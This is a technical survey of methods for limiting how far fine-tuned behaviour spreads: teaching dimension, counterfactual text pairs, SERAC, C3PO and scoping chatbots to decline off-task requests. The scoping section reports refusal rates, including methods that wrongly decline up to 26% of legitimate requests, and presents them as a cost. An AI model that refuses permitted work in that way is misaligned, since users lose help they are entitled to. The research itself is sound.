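A rule that sets a lower and an upper limit on each of d numerical features is a box in d dimensions. Goldman and Kearns showed that the teaching dimension for boxes on a grid is 2 + 2d. Two in-scope examples at opposite corners fix what the box must contain, and each of its 2d faces needs one out-of-scope example just beyond it. An interval (d = 1) therefore needs four examples, and a ten-dimensional box needs 22. With 24 possible values per feature, those 22 examples pick out one box from about 6 × 10²⁴. If one face has no out-of-scope example, the box can extend in that direction to the edge of the grid, however many examples lie beyond the other 19 faces.

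The number is similarly small for rules made of yes-or-no features, like the one in the version-space table. Two in-scope examples that differ in every irrelevant feature show that none of those features matters. One near miss for each required feature then shows that the rule needs it. A rule with r required features therefore takes r + 2 examples, so "emails to the boss" takes the four in the table.

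These counts assume a teacher who knows the rule and chooses each example. Random out-of-scope examples are much less efficient, especially when a rule has many conditions. If the rule is a box that covers half the range of each of ten independent features, a random prompt will fall outside five of the ten ranges on average, and outside exactly one only about 1% of the time. A prompt that breaks five conditions can't show that any particular one is necessary, because a rule that kept only one of the five would still exclude it.

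The difference appears even for a single threshold. Suppose all prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the behaviour belongs below some unknown point. A learner that sees random examples puts the threshold at the highest in-scope one. Its error exceeds 1% only if no example fell in the last 1% of the line below the true threshold. With m examples, the chance of this is 0.99 to the power m, which drops below 5% at m = 299, so reaching 1% error with 95% confidence takes about 300 random examples.

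If the learner can instead ask for the label of any point, it can start in the middle and halve the remaining uncertainty each time. Seven labels narrow the threshold's possible location to 1/128 of the line, or about 0.8%. A teacher who already knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just on each side. The gap widens with the required precision. For an error of 0.1%, the learner needs about 3,000 random examples or 10 chosen by halving, but still only two from the teacher.

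Halving works because the threshold lies between a known in-scope point and a known out-of-scope point. It doesn't find isolated exceptions. If emojis should stay in farewell emails to the boss, and farewells make up 1% of all emails to the boss, someone picking from those emails at random needs 100 tries on average to find a farewell.

### Why these numbers don't carry over to neural networks

The small numbers depend on assumptions that fail for language models, most importantly that the learner knows what kind of rule to expect. Twenty-two examples identify a ten-dimensional box because the learner considers only boxes. A neural network can also represent a box with a dent in one side, or a function that classifies the 22 examples correctly and behaves arbitrarily elsewhere. If every way of dividing prompts into in-scope and out-of-scope were possible, the teaching dimension would equal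 the total number of prompts, because any unlabelled prompt could be in or out of scope.

The theory also assumes that all labels are correct. Neural networks are less affected by a few wrong labels than version spaces are, because the loss averages over many examples and a single error has little influence. A single correct near miss among a thousand ordinary examples may have just as little influence. Gradient descent may therefore leave a model close to a rule that gives the wrong answer on only one example, even though a version space would eliminate that rule after one contradiction.

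Finally, teaching dimension assumes that the learner has no preference among the rules that fit the examples, so the teacher must rule out every wrong one. Neural networks don't meet this assumption, because training leads to some of the functions that fit the data much more often than to others. If a model already tends towards the intended rule, fewer examples than the theory requires may be enough. If it tends towards a rule such as "react to the word 'boss'", many well-made examples may fail until one shows the word in a prompt where the behaviour doesn't belong. So 2 + 2d is neither a minimum nor a maximum for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning examples still can't correct a wrong rule that also fits them, which is the reason a face without an out-of-scope example stays open in the theory.

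### Minimally edited text pairs

Around 2020, several research groups applied the near-miss idea to neural text classifiers. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) wanted to stop classifiers from relying on accidental clues to a reviewer's opinion, such as the film's genre. They hired crowdworkers to edit positive film reviews into negative ones and negative reviews into positive ones, keeping the text coherent and making only the necessary changes. This gave 1,707 pairs of reviews for training.

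A recurrent network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the edited ones, not far above guessing. A network trained only on the edited reviews did well on edited reviews but poorly on the originals. Training on both kinds gave high accuracy on both. After training on the originals, BERT, a larger network pretrained on a great deal of text, was only about five percentage points less accurate on the edited reviews than on the originals. Pretraining may have already taught it much of what the pairs were meant to teach. The edited training and test reviews came from the same editing process, so good results on the edited test reviews don't show that the classifier had learned the concept in general.

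In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner and colleagues (2020) used small edits to test models. Experts on ten language datasets edited test items slightly, usually changing the correct answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 25 percentage points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the accuracy of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, dropped from about 86% to 71%. Gardner and colleagues also measured how often a model answered an original item and all its edited versions correctly. On BoolQ, this happened only about 59% of the time. This measure suits a behavioural boundary well. For example, a model that never uses emojis gets every email to the boss right, but it scores zero if each email is paired with the same draft to a colleague, which must keep its emojis.

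The case for training on such pairs soon weakened. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) studied the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained RoBERTa models on 8,330 items from Kaushik and colleagues, made up of 1,666 originals and 6,664 edited versions, and on unedited sets of similar size. The models trained on the edited data generalized no better to other datasets and were sometimes less robust on difficult test items.

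Joshi and He (2022) offered an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Using a simple mathematical model and experiments on two edited datasets, they found that pairs teach a classifier to use the features annotators change, but can also stop it from learning other useful features that annotators leave unchanged.

Suppose a developer teaches the emoji rule with 500 pairs, each consisting of an email to the boss and the same email to a colleague. The recipient perfectly predicts the right behaviour, but the type of message doesn't help, because every example is an email. A model trained on these pairs may therefore drop emojis from a birthday card to the boss too. If the 500 out-of-scope examples had been recipes and cards, the model could have learned to limit the rule to emails, but it might have ignored the recipient. The developer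 needs some pairs that change the recipient and others that change the type of message, just as each face of a box needs its own out-of-scope example.

Joshi and He also found that editing can strengthen misleading clues. Adding "not" is often the easiest way to make one sentence contradict another, and if many annotators do this, a classifier can learn that "not" means contradiction. The same could happen if a developer turned in-scope prompts into near-scope ones by adding "this one is for a colleague". The model might learn the phrase instead of the distinction. Both findings suggest that the usefulness of edited examples is limited by how varied the edits are.

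These studies trained classifiers that choose between a few labels. Fine-tuning a chatbot changes how it writes, and a chatbot starts out much more capable, so the gains and failures may differ in size. The studies still show that researchers need to compare minimal pairs with an equal number of ordinary examples before attributing any gain to the pairing.

### Examples attached to a written definition

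Modern language models can also read a definition of the intended boundary. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested what examples add to such a definition, using criteria for judging texts, such as "delivery and timing craft" in humour. They put the definition and examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights, so their experiments concern prompting rather than training.

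A model labelled a set of texts "yes" or "no" using a criterion's name and definition. It then saw 30 of these labelled texts without the definition, wrote a rule to explain them, and applied that rule to new texts. Spangher and colleagues measured how much the labels from the reconstructed rule revealed about the labels from the original definition, which they call recovery. Recovery is zero bits if the two sets of labels are unrelated and can reach one bit if they match perfectly and half the answers are "yes".

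Recovery across 236 criteria averaged 0.046 bits when the prompt gave only the definition and 0.048 bits when it also listed examples that did and didn't meet the definition. This difference understates any effect of the examples, because the selection procedure found no useful ones for 131 of the criteria and left their prompts unchanged. Even if the whole gain came from the other 105, it would average only about 0.004 bits per criterion. By comparison, recovery on the 131 unchanged prompts varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.025 bits.

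Spangher and colleagues found no selection method that beat arbitrary examples with the same kind of label. The nearest equivalent to near misses was a set of three pairs of very similar texts to which the model confidently gave opposite labels. These raised recovery by 0.004 bits. Four randomly drawn texts with the model's own labels raised it by an average of 0.006 bits across 449 criteria for two of the larger models, and slightly lowered it for some smaller ones.

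Much of the small gain from random examples had little to do with the boundary. The examples partly just made Llama-70B more likely to answer "yes" at all. With only the definition, it answered "no" to every new text for 121 of the 449 criteria, and with four labelled texts in the prompt, that number fell to 92.

The experiment is a weak test of near misses as a teaching method. In most versions, including the one with similar pairs, the model itself had labelled the examples using the definition, so they repeated judgements it had already made, whereas Winston's teacher told the program something it didn't know. The measure could also miss knowledge that the model couldn't express as a written rule. Spangher and colleagues checked this by passing on labelled texts in place of the rule, but this recovered even less. With Llama-70B, recovery was 0.030 bits from four texts, compared with 0.043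 from the rule.

One version did use true labels. Models had to recognise the work of 12 humour writers, using either six pieces by the writer and six by others or a description of the writer's voice padded to the same length. The pieces improved accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points across the two largest Llama and two largest Qwen models tested, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as the standard for success.

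The results also show a risk in asking a model to write a developer's near-scope examples. Spangher and colleagues had models write two short texts that met each criterion and two that didn't, then asked the same models to label the texts using the definition. Llama-70B's labels matched the intended ones only 82% of the time. For absurdist humour, it labelled all four of its texts as absurdist, including the two it had written as counterexamples.

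## Verbal feedback that should apply only in some situations

Researchers who edit single facts in a trained model also have to control how far a change spreads. An edit that makes Boris Johnson the British prime minister should change the answer to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" but not the answers to questions about other countries. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin et al., 2022) defines the *scope* of an edit as all the inputs whose correct answer it changes. Its system, SERAC, leaves the original model untouched and stores each edit in a memory. A separate classifier estimates the probability that a new question is in the scope of each stored edit. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second model answers using that edit as part of its input. Otherwise the original model answers. The classifier learns from edits paired with questions, labelled 1 if the question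 is in scope and 0 if it isn't.

Mitchell and colleagues tested SERAC on near-scope inputs, which they call hard out-of-scope inputs. For example, an edit about what type of vessel the USS Lawrence was should not change the answer about the USS Sumner. On a test set that included such questions, SERAC gave the right new answer to 91% of in-scope questions and changed 2.8% of out-of-scope answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the edits gave the right new answer to 32% and changed 10.9%. In a fact-checking task, SERAC's classifier recognised 99.3% of easy out-of-scope claims but only 70.6% of hard ones. Claims in that task often differ from the edit only in a number, such as 105,000 deaths instead of 111,000.

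*Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) later found a bigger gap. When asked unrelated questions about the subject of an edit, SERAC preserved the original behaviour on only 33.1% of them, compared with 89.3% of questions about neighbouring subjects. The classifier had probably learned to treat the subject's name as the sign that an edit applied. Adding more out-of-scope examples to its training raised the first figure to 63.4% and left the second almost unchanged at 89.4%. A classifier can therefore look nearly perfect if its tests leave out the same kind of out-of-scope example that its training did.

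SERAC also accepts edits written as short descriptions, such as a topic and the opinion a chatbot should have of it. But it needs a large collection of edits to train on, and its extra models have to run alongside the original one. Eric Mitchell and Chelsea Finn, who worked on SERAC, later worked with Stephan and colleagues on C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization). C3PO starts from one sentence of feedback and trains both the behaviour and its limit into the model's own weights. It has no classifier to route prompts, so the training examples have to teach the model when the feedback applies.

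### From one sentence to a training set

GPT-4 first lists categories of prompts that are slightly broader than the rule's topic. For the earlier rule that specific Python coding questions should get only a code snippet, a category might be "choosing tools for a programming project". The categories are broader because each has to supply both prompts where the rule applies and prompts where it doesn't. GPT-4 also revises any category in which an out-of-scope prompt would be hard to write.

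Within each category, GPT-4 then writes in-scope prompts, such as “Write a basic Queue class in Python”, and near-scope ones, such as “Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?” The unrelated prompts, like the question about the Haitian revolution, don't need to be tailored to the feedback, so Stephan and colleagues draw them from the Open Instruction Generalist dataset, a public collection that ranges from maths problems to casual chat.

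The reference model answers all these prompts. Its answers to the near-scope and unrelated prompts become training targets unchanged. For each in-scope prompt, a language model receives the prompt, the answer and the feedback, and revises the answer to follow the feedback while keeping everything else that matters. For example, if the reference model surrounded its Queue class with three paragraphs of explanation, the revised answer would be only the code. The original and revised answers then form a preference pair, with the revised answer preferred.

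The instructions to GPT-4 exclude borderline prompts from both sets. In-scope prompts must fall so clearly within the topic that a person applying the feedback would always need to edit the answer, and near-scope prompts so clearly outside it that the person never would. A request for a Python function with an explanation of how it works belongs to neither set. Excluding such prompts makes wrong labels less likely, but the model must then infer how to handle ambiguous cases from the clear examples on either side.

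GPT-4 also has to check its own near-scope prompts, because some of them may turn out to be in scope. In the worked example in its instructions, the topic to avoid is the quality of Airbus aeroplanes. One draft prompt asks for a news article about an Airbus crash caused by a quality problem, which is clearly in scope, so the revision changes the manufacturer to Boeing. Llama-70B made the same kind of mistake when it wrote absurdist texts as counterexamples to absurdism.

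The Airbus prompts differ from the topic in several ways. Questions about Boeing accidents change the manufacturer, a question about Airbus's satellite business changes the product, and a question about the chance of surviving a plane crash mentions neither Airbus nor quality. In teaching theory's terms, they lie beyond different faces of the box. But the recipe includes no check that every condition of a rule has its own near-scope prompts.

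### The combined loss

Training minimises the sum of three terms:

P + λ₁U + λ₂N

P is the DPO loss on the in-scope preference pairs. U and N are the average cross-entropy on the reference model's answers to the unrelated and near-scope prompts, so these two terms are a weighted form of data mixing. They hold the model to its old answers, and P changes the answers the feedback is about. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a dispreferred answer y⁻, the DPO loss is

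P = −log σ( β [ log (q(y⁺)/p(y⁺)) − log (q(y⁻)/p(y⁻)) ] )

As before, p belongs to the reference model and q to the model in training. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model in training may move from the reference model. Text that both answers share, such as the Queue class, changes both logarithms by similar amounts, so its effects largely cancel out. The result therefore depends mostly on where the answers differ, in this case the three paragraphs of explanation.

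Stephan and colleagues also derive what P alone would lead to in the ideal case. If r(y) is the probability that the revision step produces answer y, the trained model's probability becomes proportional to

p(y) · (r(y)/p(y))^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model gives bare code 20% of the time and the revised answers are bare code 60% of the time. With β = 1, the trained model would give bare code 60% of the time, matching the revisions. With β = 0.5 it would do so 90% of the time, and with β = 0.1, the value used for C3PO, more than 99.99% of the time. In theory, DPO can therefore produce a stronger version of the behaviour than its examples show. Real training doesn't fully follow the formula. Lowering β to 0.05 weakened adherence to the feedback and increased its spread.

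A search over the two weights showed that both had to be above zero. Beyond that, the weight on unrelated prompts mattered little, and Stephan and colleagues set it to 0.2. The results were much more sensitive to the near-scope weight. Raising it above 0.1 drastically reduced in-scope adherence and barely reduced overgeneralization any further. This would be expected if the model only partly separates near-scope prompts from in-scope ones, because anything that preserves the old behaviour on the question about Julia would then also preserve it on the request for a Queue class.

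### Results on 100 pieces of feedback

Stephan and colleagues wrote 50 pieces of feedback themselves and had GPT-4 write another 50. Examples include using a heart or kiss emoji in texts to a girlfriend called Maddie and using alliteration in suggested brand names. For each piece, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open chat model, using LoRA at rank 64. Each copy's training data included 960 near-scope and 960 unrelated examples.

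To score a model, the researchers compared each of its answers with the reference model's answer to the same prompt. For 14 pieces of feedback, such as those about length or a particular word, a simple program decided which answer followed the feedback better. For the rest, GPT-4 judged the answers on a five-point scale, and the researchers converted its ratings to scores from −1 to 1. In-scope adherence is the average score on in-scope prompts. Out-of-scope change is the average absolute score on near-scope and unrelated prompts. The overall score is the average of in-scope adherence and one minus out-of-scope change.

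C3PO had five competitors. In-Context puts the feedback into every prompt with an instruction to apply it only where it is relevant, and In-Context + CoT has the model first reason about whether it is. SCD, or supervised context distillation, is ordinary fine-tuning on the revised answers. SCD + Negatives adds a weighted cross-entropy loss on the same near-scope and unrelated examples that C3PO uses. DPO is C3PO without those examples. These are the figures in the preprint of February 2024:

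| Method | In-scope adherence | Out-of-scope change | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Context | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| In-Context + CoT | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| SCD | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.6005 |
| SCD + Negatives | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.4045 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.7065 |

C3PO has the best overall score by a clear margin. The abstract of the version published at ICML, a machine learning conference, describes its adherence as comparable to prompting and reports a 30% reduction in overgeneralization. "Comparable" is generous, since C3PO scores 0.563 on adherence and prompting scores 0.677. The 30% is lower than the reduction in the preprint's table, where out-of-scope change falls from 0.503 to 0.150, a drop of 35 points or 70% of the starting value.

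An unchanged model would ideally score 0 for both adherence and change, and so 0.5 overall, but DPO scored lower. Its large out-of-scope change is expected, since all its preference pairs came from in-scope prompts. Its low adherence is more surprising, and adding almost two thousand examples of *not* following the feedback raised it from 0.326 to 0.563.

One possible explanation is that DPO's loss depends only on how the two answers compare. The loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the dispreferred answer's probability falls faster, and the lost probability can shift to text that is neither a good answer nor a faithful use of the feedback. Training on ordinary answers would keep the model closer to fluent text. If that is right, the 1,920 examples helped keep the model fluent as well as teaching it the boundary, and some of C3PO's advantage over DPO comes from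 that fluency. The need for a near-scope weight above zero suggests that the boundary mattered too, but the table has no row that leaves out only the near-scope examples.

### Why the same examples cost SCD more

Adding the out-of-scope examples to SCD halved its out-of-scope change, from 0.269 to 0.133, but also cut its adherence from 0.470 to 0.367. C3PO had similar out-of-scope change, 0.150, and much higher adherence. Both methods used the same boundary examples, so the difference came from how they learned the behaviour itself.

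SCD learns by copying the revised answers, and most words in a revised answer may have little to do with the feedback. An emoji-free email to the boss still contains a greeting, some news and a sign-off, and cross-entropy gives each of those tokens the same weight as the one that replaces an emoji. Only a small part of the loss therefore teaches the new behaviour, and a pull towards ordinary answers on similar prompts can easily offset much of it. In DPO, the text that the original and revised answers share largely cancels, and with β at 0.1 the training target goes beyond the revised answers. C3PO could lose some of the behaviour to the out-of-scope terms and still keep most of what it needs. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't test it directly.

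Whether SCD + Negatives is worthwhile depends on how adherence and change are weighted. Its overall score hardly improved because the formula weights them equally. A developer whose assistant mostly receives out-of-scope prompts might give adherence a tenth of the weight, in which case SCD + Negatives would score 0.817 and C3PO 0.821. An unchanged model would score 0.9 on that weighting, so when a rule applies this rarely, any of these methods is worth its side effects only if the rule is important to the user.

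In-Context + CoT showed a similar trade-off without any training, as both change and adherence fell sharply when the model first reasoned about whether the feedback applied. Mistral-7B was a small model even in early 2024. More capable models are probably better at judging relevance, so the two prompting rows are likely to be the most dated part of the table.

### A stricter constraint

Stephan and colleagues also tried replacing cross-entropy on the out-of-scope answers with a full KL penalty, but in-scope adherence dropped substantially. They suggest that a model may need some freedom to change its probabilities subtly, even on prompts where its visible behaviour should stay the same.

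Cross-entropy on samples from the reference model has the same average gradient as the KL penalty, so the result is surprising at first. But there were few samples, and the Mistral settings shifted the target by cutting off the least likely tokens. With the same 1,920 prompts, the KL penalty also constrains the network in many more directions, some of which the network may have needed to learn the Queue rule.

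The experiment doesn't show that KL penalties are generally worse. A lower weight might have restored much of the adherence, since the model was already very sensitive to the near-scope weight in the milder version. In later experiments on confining bad medical advice, the KL penalty worked better than the other constraint.

### Several rules in one model

A user who gives one piece of feedback will probably give more. Stephan and colleagues trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of 20 pieces of feedback, grouped the adapters into ten pairs, and added the weights within each pair. Adherence to the feedback barely fell, and out-of-scope behaviour changed by the same amount as with single adapters.

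That is encouraging, but rules from one user might conflict, which two rules chosen independently seldom do. GPT-4's instructions for writing feedback include the examples of being more concise in emails to a boss called Jared and using German in emails to a colleague called Max. An email to Max is an obvious near-scope prompt for the Jared rule, and the reference model would answer it in English. The boundary examples for the Jared rule would then train the model to break the Max rule. A developer could avoid this by taking the ordinary answers from a model that already follows the earlier rules.

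### How much the test can show

GPT-4 wrote half of the 100 pieces of feedback, generated prompts from the feedback, and judged the answers for 86 pieces. If GPT-4 classifies brochures or work emails differently from a user, the same error could enter both the training data and the scores, and the results would still look fine. A program scored the answers for the other 14 pieces, which avoids errors in GPT-4's judging, but GPT-4 still generated the prompts.

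The test prompts were new to the trained models but came from the same sources as the training prompts. For the unrelated prompts, Stephan and colleagues split each of the dataset's 32 categories, using 80% for training and validation and the rest for testing, so every category in the test had also appeared in training. The scores show that the limit held on new prompts of familiar kinds, as it did even for Model C in the invented emoji table. They don't show whether it would hold for a kind of request that the generator never produced.

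The near-scope prompts are also not always near misses in Winston's sense. One piece of feedback asks for a question-and-answer format in a healthcare clinic's brochures, and one of its near-scope test prompts is about developing a chatbot that helps patients with health insurance. That prompt changes the type of document, the organisation and the subject. A memo to the staff of the same clinic would test the boundary more precisely. The rules are also simple. GPT-4 had to build each piece of feedback it wrote by joining an effect to a domain with a word like "when" or "for", which left little room for exceptions such as "unless it is a farewell email".

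The measure of out-of-scope change has a flaw that probably makes every method look somewhat worse than it is. Suppose the reference model writes "lol" in 30% of its texts to colleagues and training doesn't change that rate. If one answer is sampled independently from each model, only one of the two would contain "lol" 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Because the measure ignores the sign of each difference, it would record a change of 0.42 despite no change in the rate. The effect is small for behaviours that are very rare or almost universal outside the rule's scope. It could still account for part of the 0.133 and the 0.150, and the gap between those two figures is too small to matter in any case.

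A response can also follow the feedback and still be poor. In a sample response that Stephan and colleagues print, the C3PO model writes the clinic's brochure as questions and answers, as the feedback requires. But the first answer in the brochure breaks off after “These programs include:”, and several later ones repeat the same sentence almost word for word. One sample is weak evidence, but such faults wouldn't lower the score on a scale that rates only how well a response implements the feedback.

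The experiment used 960 boundary examples of each kind throughout. This much data is easy to generate when a language model writes the prompts and the reference model answers them, but it is a lot for one sentence of feedback, and the experiment does not show whether 50 would have been enough. More passes over the same data were no substitute for better data. They made little difference and sometimes increased adherence on near-scope and unrelated prompts.

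### Later work on verbal feedback

Some later research uses verbal feedback for a different purpose. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues that comments carry many kinds of cues and that turning them into numerical rewards can be arbitrary, so it trains on the words directly. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, groups this with methods that show the model a critique during training and teach it which response goes with that critique. Such critiques usually concern one answer, whereas the feedback in C3PO is a standing rule, and the model must judge each time whether it applies.

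The survey warns that models trained this way may learn to follow critiques indiscriminately, even when the critique is wrong. The In-Context method failed in a similar way, since the feedback was always in the prompt and the model often applied it to unrelated requests. A training set in which every critique deserves to be followed doesn't teach the model to check whether it should follow one. Applying C3PO's approach here would mean adding critiques that the model should ignore, each paired with the answer it would have given without the critique.

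## Restricting a model to one kind of task

The tests of C3PO used only kinds of request that had also appeared in training. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) made kinds of request left out of training a main part of its experiments. The study starts from the familiar problem that company chatbots answer requests unrelated to their task, as when a shopping assistant gives a customer coding advice. It calls the remedy *scoping*. A scoped model answers requests that belong to its task as well as it did before and declines all others. The study first appeared as a preprint in October 2024, and the version in the AAAI conference proceedings of March 2026 gives the same main figures.

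The behaviour to confine here is answering, so accepted requests are in scope and all others are out of scope. For the emoji rule, the out-of-scope examples preserved what the original model already did, such as using emojis in a birthday message to a friend. Here they have to teach the model to refuse, because the original model would answer the coding question, and the refusal has to generalise to every other subject a customer might raise. A penalty for departing from the reference model can therefore protect only the accepted task.

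### Ten kinds of task

Most of the prompts come from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks, each with a written instruction and many examples. Yunis and colleagues picked tasks that a program could score and grouped them by kind. They used seven kinds for both training and testing: sentiment analysis, toxic language detection, summarization, text completion, story composition, dialogue generation and program execution, which means working out the result of a described function. There are ten kinds in total, including question answering, the GSM8k maths problems and Alpaca, a set of general requests such as asking for a lunch recipe.

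For each experiment, the researchers chose some kinds of task to accept and some to reject. They normally trained the model on 2,048 prompts for each side, divided evenly among the tasks on that side, and tested it on all ten kinds. They report how often the model declined requests of the accepted kinds, the rejected kinds, and the kinds not seen in training. They also score its answers to requests of the accepted kinds, by accuracy or by word overlap with a reference answer.

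### The methods

The simplest method is to instruct the assistant in the system prompt to handle only one task, such as sentiment analysis, and to reply “I cannot answer that.” to everything else. All the other methods keep this prompt during training and testing, so their results show what training adds.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the dataset's own answers as targets for accepted prompts and the fixed refusal as the target for rejected ones, and weights the two losses equally. DPO turns the same material into preference pairs, with the answer preferred on accepted prompts and the refusal preferred on rejected ones. These pairs come from both sides of the boundary, unlike C3PO's, which all came from one side.

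A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input. For each layer, Yunis and colleagues average the activations over the prompt, leaving out the first position because its values are abnormally large, and scale the result to length 1. They join the vectors from all layers and feed them to a two-layer network, whose output determines whether the model may answer. Like SERAC, this method enforces the limit with a separate classifier and does not change the model's weights.

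Representation rerouting comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, who designed it to interrupt harmful output. Let h be the activations of the model in training and h₀ those of the original model on the same text. Yunis and colleagues use these two loss terms:

- on rejected prompts: max(0, cos(h, h₀))
- on accepted prompts: ‖h − h₀‖²

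The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If h₀ is (3, 4), the first term is 1 for h = (3, 4), 0.96 for (4, 3) and 0 for (4, −3). Because of the max, it stays at 0 if h turns further, towards (−3, −4). Many directions are at right angles to h₀, and the loss does not specifically reward one that leads to a polite refusal. In practice the model often breaks down and repeats itself, which Yunis and colleagues count as declining. A company would have to detect the broken text and show the customer something else.

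The term for accepted prompts is a hidden-state penalty like the one Kaczér and colleagues tried without success against emergent misalignment. Here it only has to protect the accepted task while the rerouting term changes how the model processes rejected prompts. Zou and colleagues start rerouting at weight α and the penalty at zero, and both reach α/2 at the end of training. Training therefore first moves the model away from its old activations on rejected prompts, then puts increasing weight on preserving its activations on accepted ones.

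### Seen and unseen kinds

In one experiment, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 had to accept six kinds of language task and reject program execution and maths problems. In another, it had to accept program execution and maths problems and reject the language tasks. All figures are percentages of requests rejected.

| Method | Language accepted: accepted requests | Language accepted: seen rejected kinds | Language accepted: unseen kinds | Maths and programs accepted: accepted requests | Maths and programs accepted: seen rejected kinds | Maths and programs accepted: unseen kinds |
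|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10 | 70 | 42 | 16 | 33 | 28 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 95 | 28 | 0 | 99 | 52 |
| DPO | 1 | 100 | 54 | 1 | 100 | 78 |
| Rerouting | 10 | 100 | 79 | 16 | 100 | 96 |
| Fine-tuning, then rerouting | 7 | 100 | 54 | 26 | 100 | 64 |
| Probe | 19 | 100 | 91 | 4 | 100 | 93 |

When the training examples of requests to reject covered only maths and programs, the fine-tuned model declined 95% of requests of those kinds but 28% of requests of unseen kinds, a lower rate than the untrained model achieved with the system prompt alone. The fine-tuned model may have learned that maths and programs were the only forbidden subjects, and so followed its prompt's general instruction less closely. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports a similar side effect. Fine-tuning on careful refusals in five areas of risk left the model much less safe than the original on prompts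 outside those areas. Those prompts were also adversarial, so the change of subject may not be the whole cause.

Rerouting declined 79% of the unseen kinds and the probe declined 91%. Both learned from the same prompts as supervised fine-tuning, and those prompts fit both "decline maths and programs" and "decline everything but these language tasks". The method therefore strongly influences which rule a model learns from ambiguous data. Yunis and colleagues suggest that the rerouting objective is easier to optimise when the data have little variety. They also found that supervised fine-tuning and DPO change the model's activations only near the end of the prompt, while rerouting changes them throughout. Neither fully explains why the change extends to subjects absent from the training data.

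The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. In both experiments, eight of the ten kinds appear in training, so only question answering and Alpaca are unseen. The paper gives spreads of 16 points around the 28% and 23 points around the 79%. Alpaca's general requests probably also include some for stories or summaries, which a model that accepts language tasks should answer. Some answers counted as failures of supervised fine-tuning may therefore be correct, and some of the probe's successes may be mistakes. This overlap should matter less when the model accepts only maths and programs, where the gap is almost as wide, with 52% for supervised fine-tuning against 96% for rerouting and 93% for the probe.

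Methods that decline more unseen kinds of request also decline more legitimate ones. The probe wrongly declined 19% of legitimate language requests, while supervised fine-tuning declined only 1%. If the language assistant received 900 legitimate requests and 100 of unseen kinds, then at the rates in the table supervised fine-tuning would make 81 mistakes, rerouting 111 and the probe 180. If half of the 1,000 requests were of unseen kinds, supervised fine-tuning would make 365 mistakes, rerouting 155 and the probe 140. A developer who expects few stray requests could therefore reasonably prefer supervised fine-tuning, even though it generalizes worst.

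Rerouting wrongly declined 10% and 16% of the requests it should have accepted, the same rates as the system prompt alone. Its penalty on these requests keeps the model close to its behaviour under the system prompt, including the mistaken refusals. A better system prompt or a more capable starting model might therefore prevent many of them. The penalty also leaves answer quality almost unchanged, at 0.25 for language tasks and 0.14 for maths and programs. Supervised fine-tuning raised quality to 0.46 and 0.26, though part of that gain may come from copying the format of the reference answers.

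According to the abstract, applying supervised fine-tuning first and rerouting afterwards can often give the benefits of both methods. In these two experiments, the combination kept the better answers but lost much of rerouting's advantage on unseen kinds. It also wrongly declined 26% of the maths and program requests, more than any other method.

### More kinds or more prompts

To study variety, Yunis and colleagues had three models accept only sentiment analysis and drew the rejected prompts from one to four other kinds of task. There were always 2,048 rejected prompts, so four kinds would supply 512 each. Rerouting compared well with supervised fine-tuning when there were few kinds, but supervised fine-tuning became much stronger as kinds were added. When Mistral had to accept summarization or program execution instead, DPO also improved with variety, while rerouting got worse.

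The total number of prompts stayed fixed, so extra data can't explain why supervised fine-tuning generalized better with more kinds of prompts. But the design doesn't show that 512 prompts of a kind are as good as 2,048, since the benefit of more kinds may have outweighed a loss from having fewer of each. It also doesn't separate the number of kinds from their content. Story composition may help a great deal because it resembles many general requests, while another classification task might add almost nothing.

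The set of unseen kinds also shrinks as more kinds are rejected in training. With sentiment analysis accepted and one kind rejected, eight kinds remain to test generalization, and with four rejected, five remain. Suppose a model trained on one rejected kind declines 90% of requests in five unseen kinds and 30% in the other three, for an average of 67.5%. If those three move into training, the average over the remaining five is 90%, even if the model declines no more of their requests than before. The average could instead fall if the kinds moved into training were ones the model already declined often. The size of the gain from variety is therefore uncertain. Scoring every model on the same few kinds, never used in training, would have avoided the problem.

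Another experiment varied the number of prompts while keeping six rejected kinds. Most methods worked quite well with as few as 128 prompts. If that number counts only the rejected prompts, there were about 21 of each kind. With sentiment analysis as the accepted task, the results of supervised fine-tuning stayed roughly level as the data grew. DPO needed more data to do well on program execution. Rerouting's results rose and fell unpredictably, perhaps because it is hard to turn the activations of many different prompts away from their original directions at once.

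All six kinds of prompt were present at every size, so the result doesn't show that 128 prompts of any sort are enough. Together, the two experiments suggest that a developer using supervised fine-tuning should add new kinds of request before collecting more prompts of a kind already covered, which is consistent with the teaching dimension of a box. The number 128 may not carry over to other behaviours, since a fixed refusal is probably easier to learn than the rules that C3PO taught.

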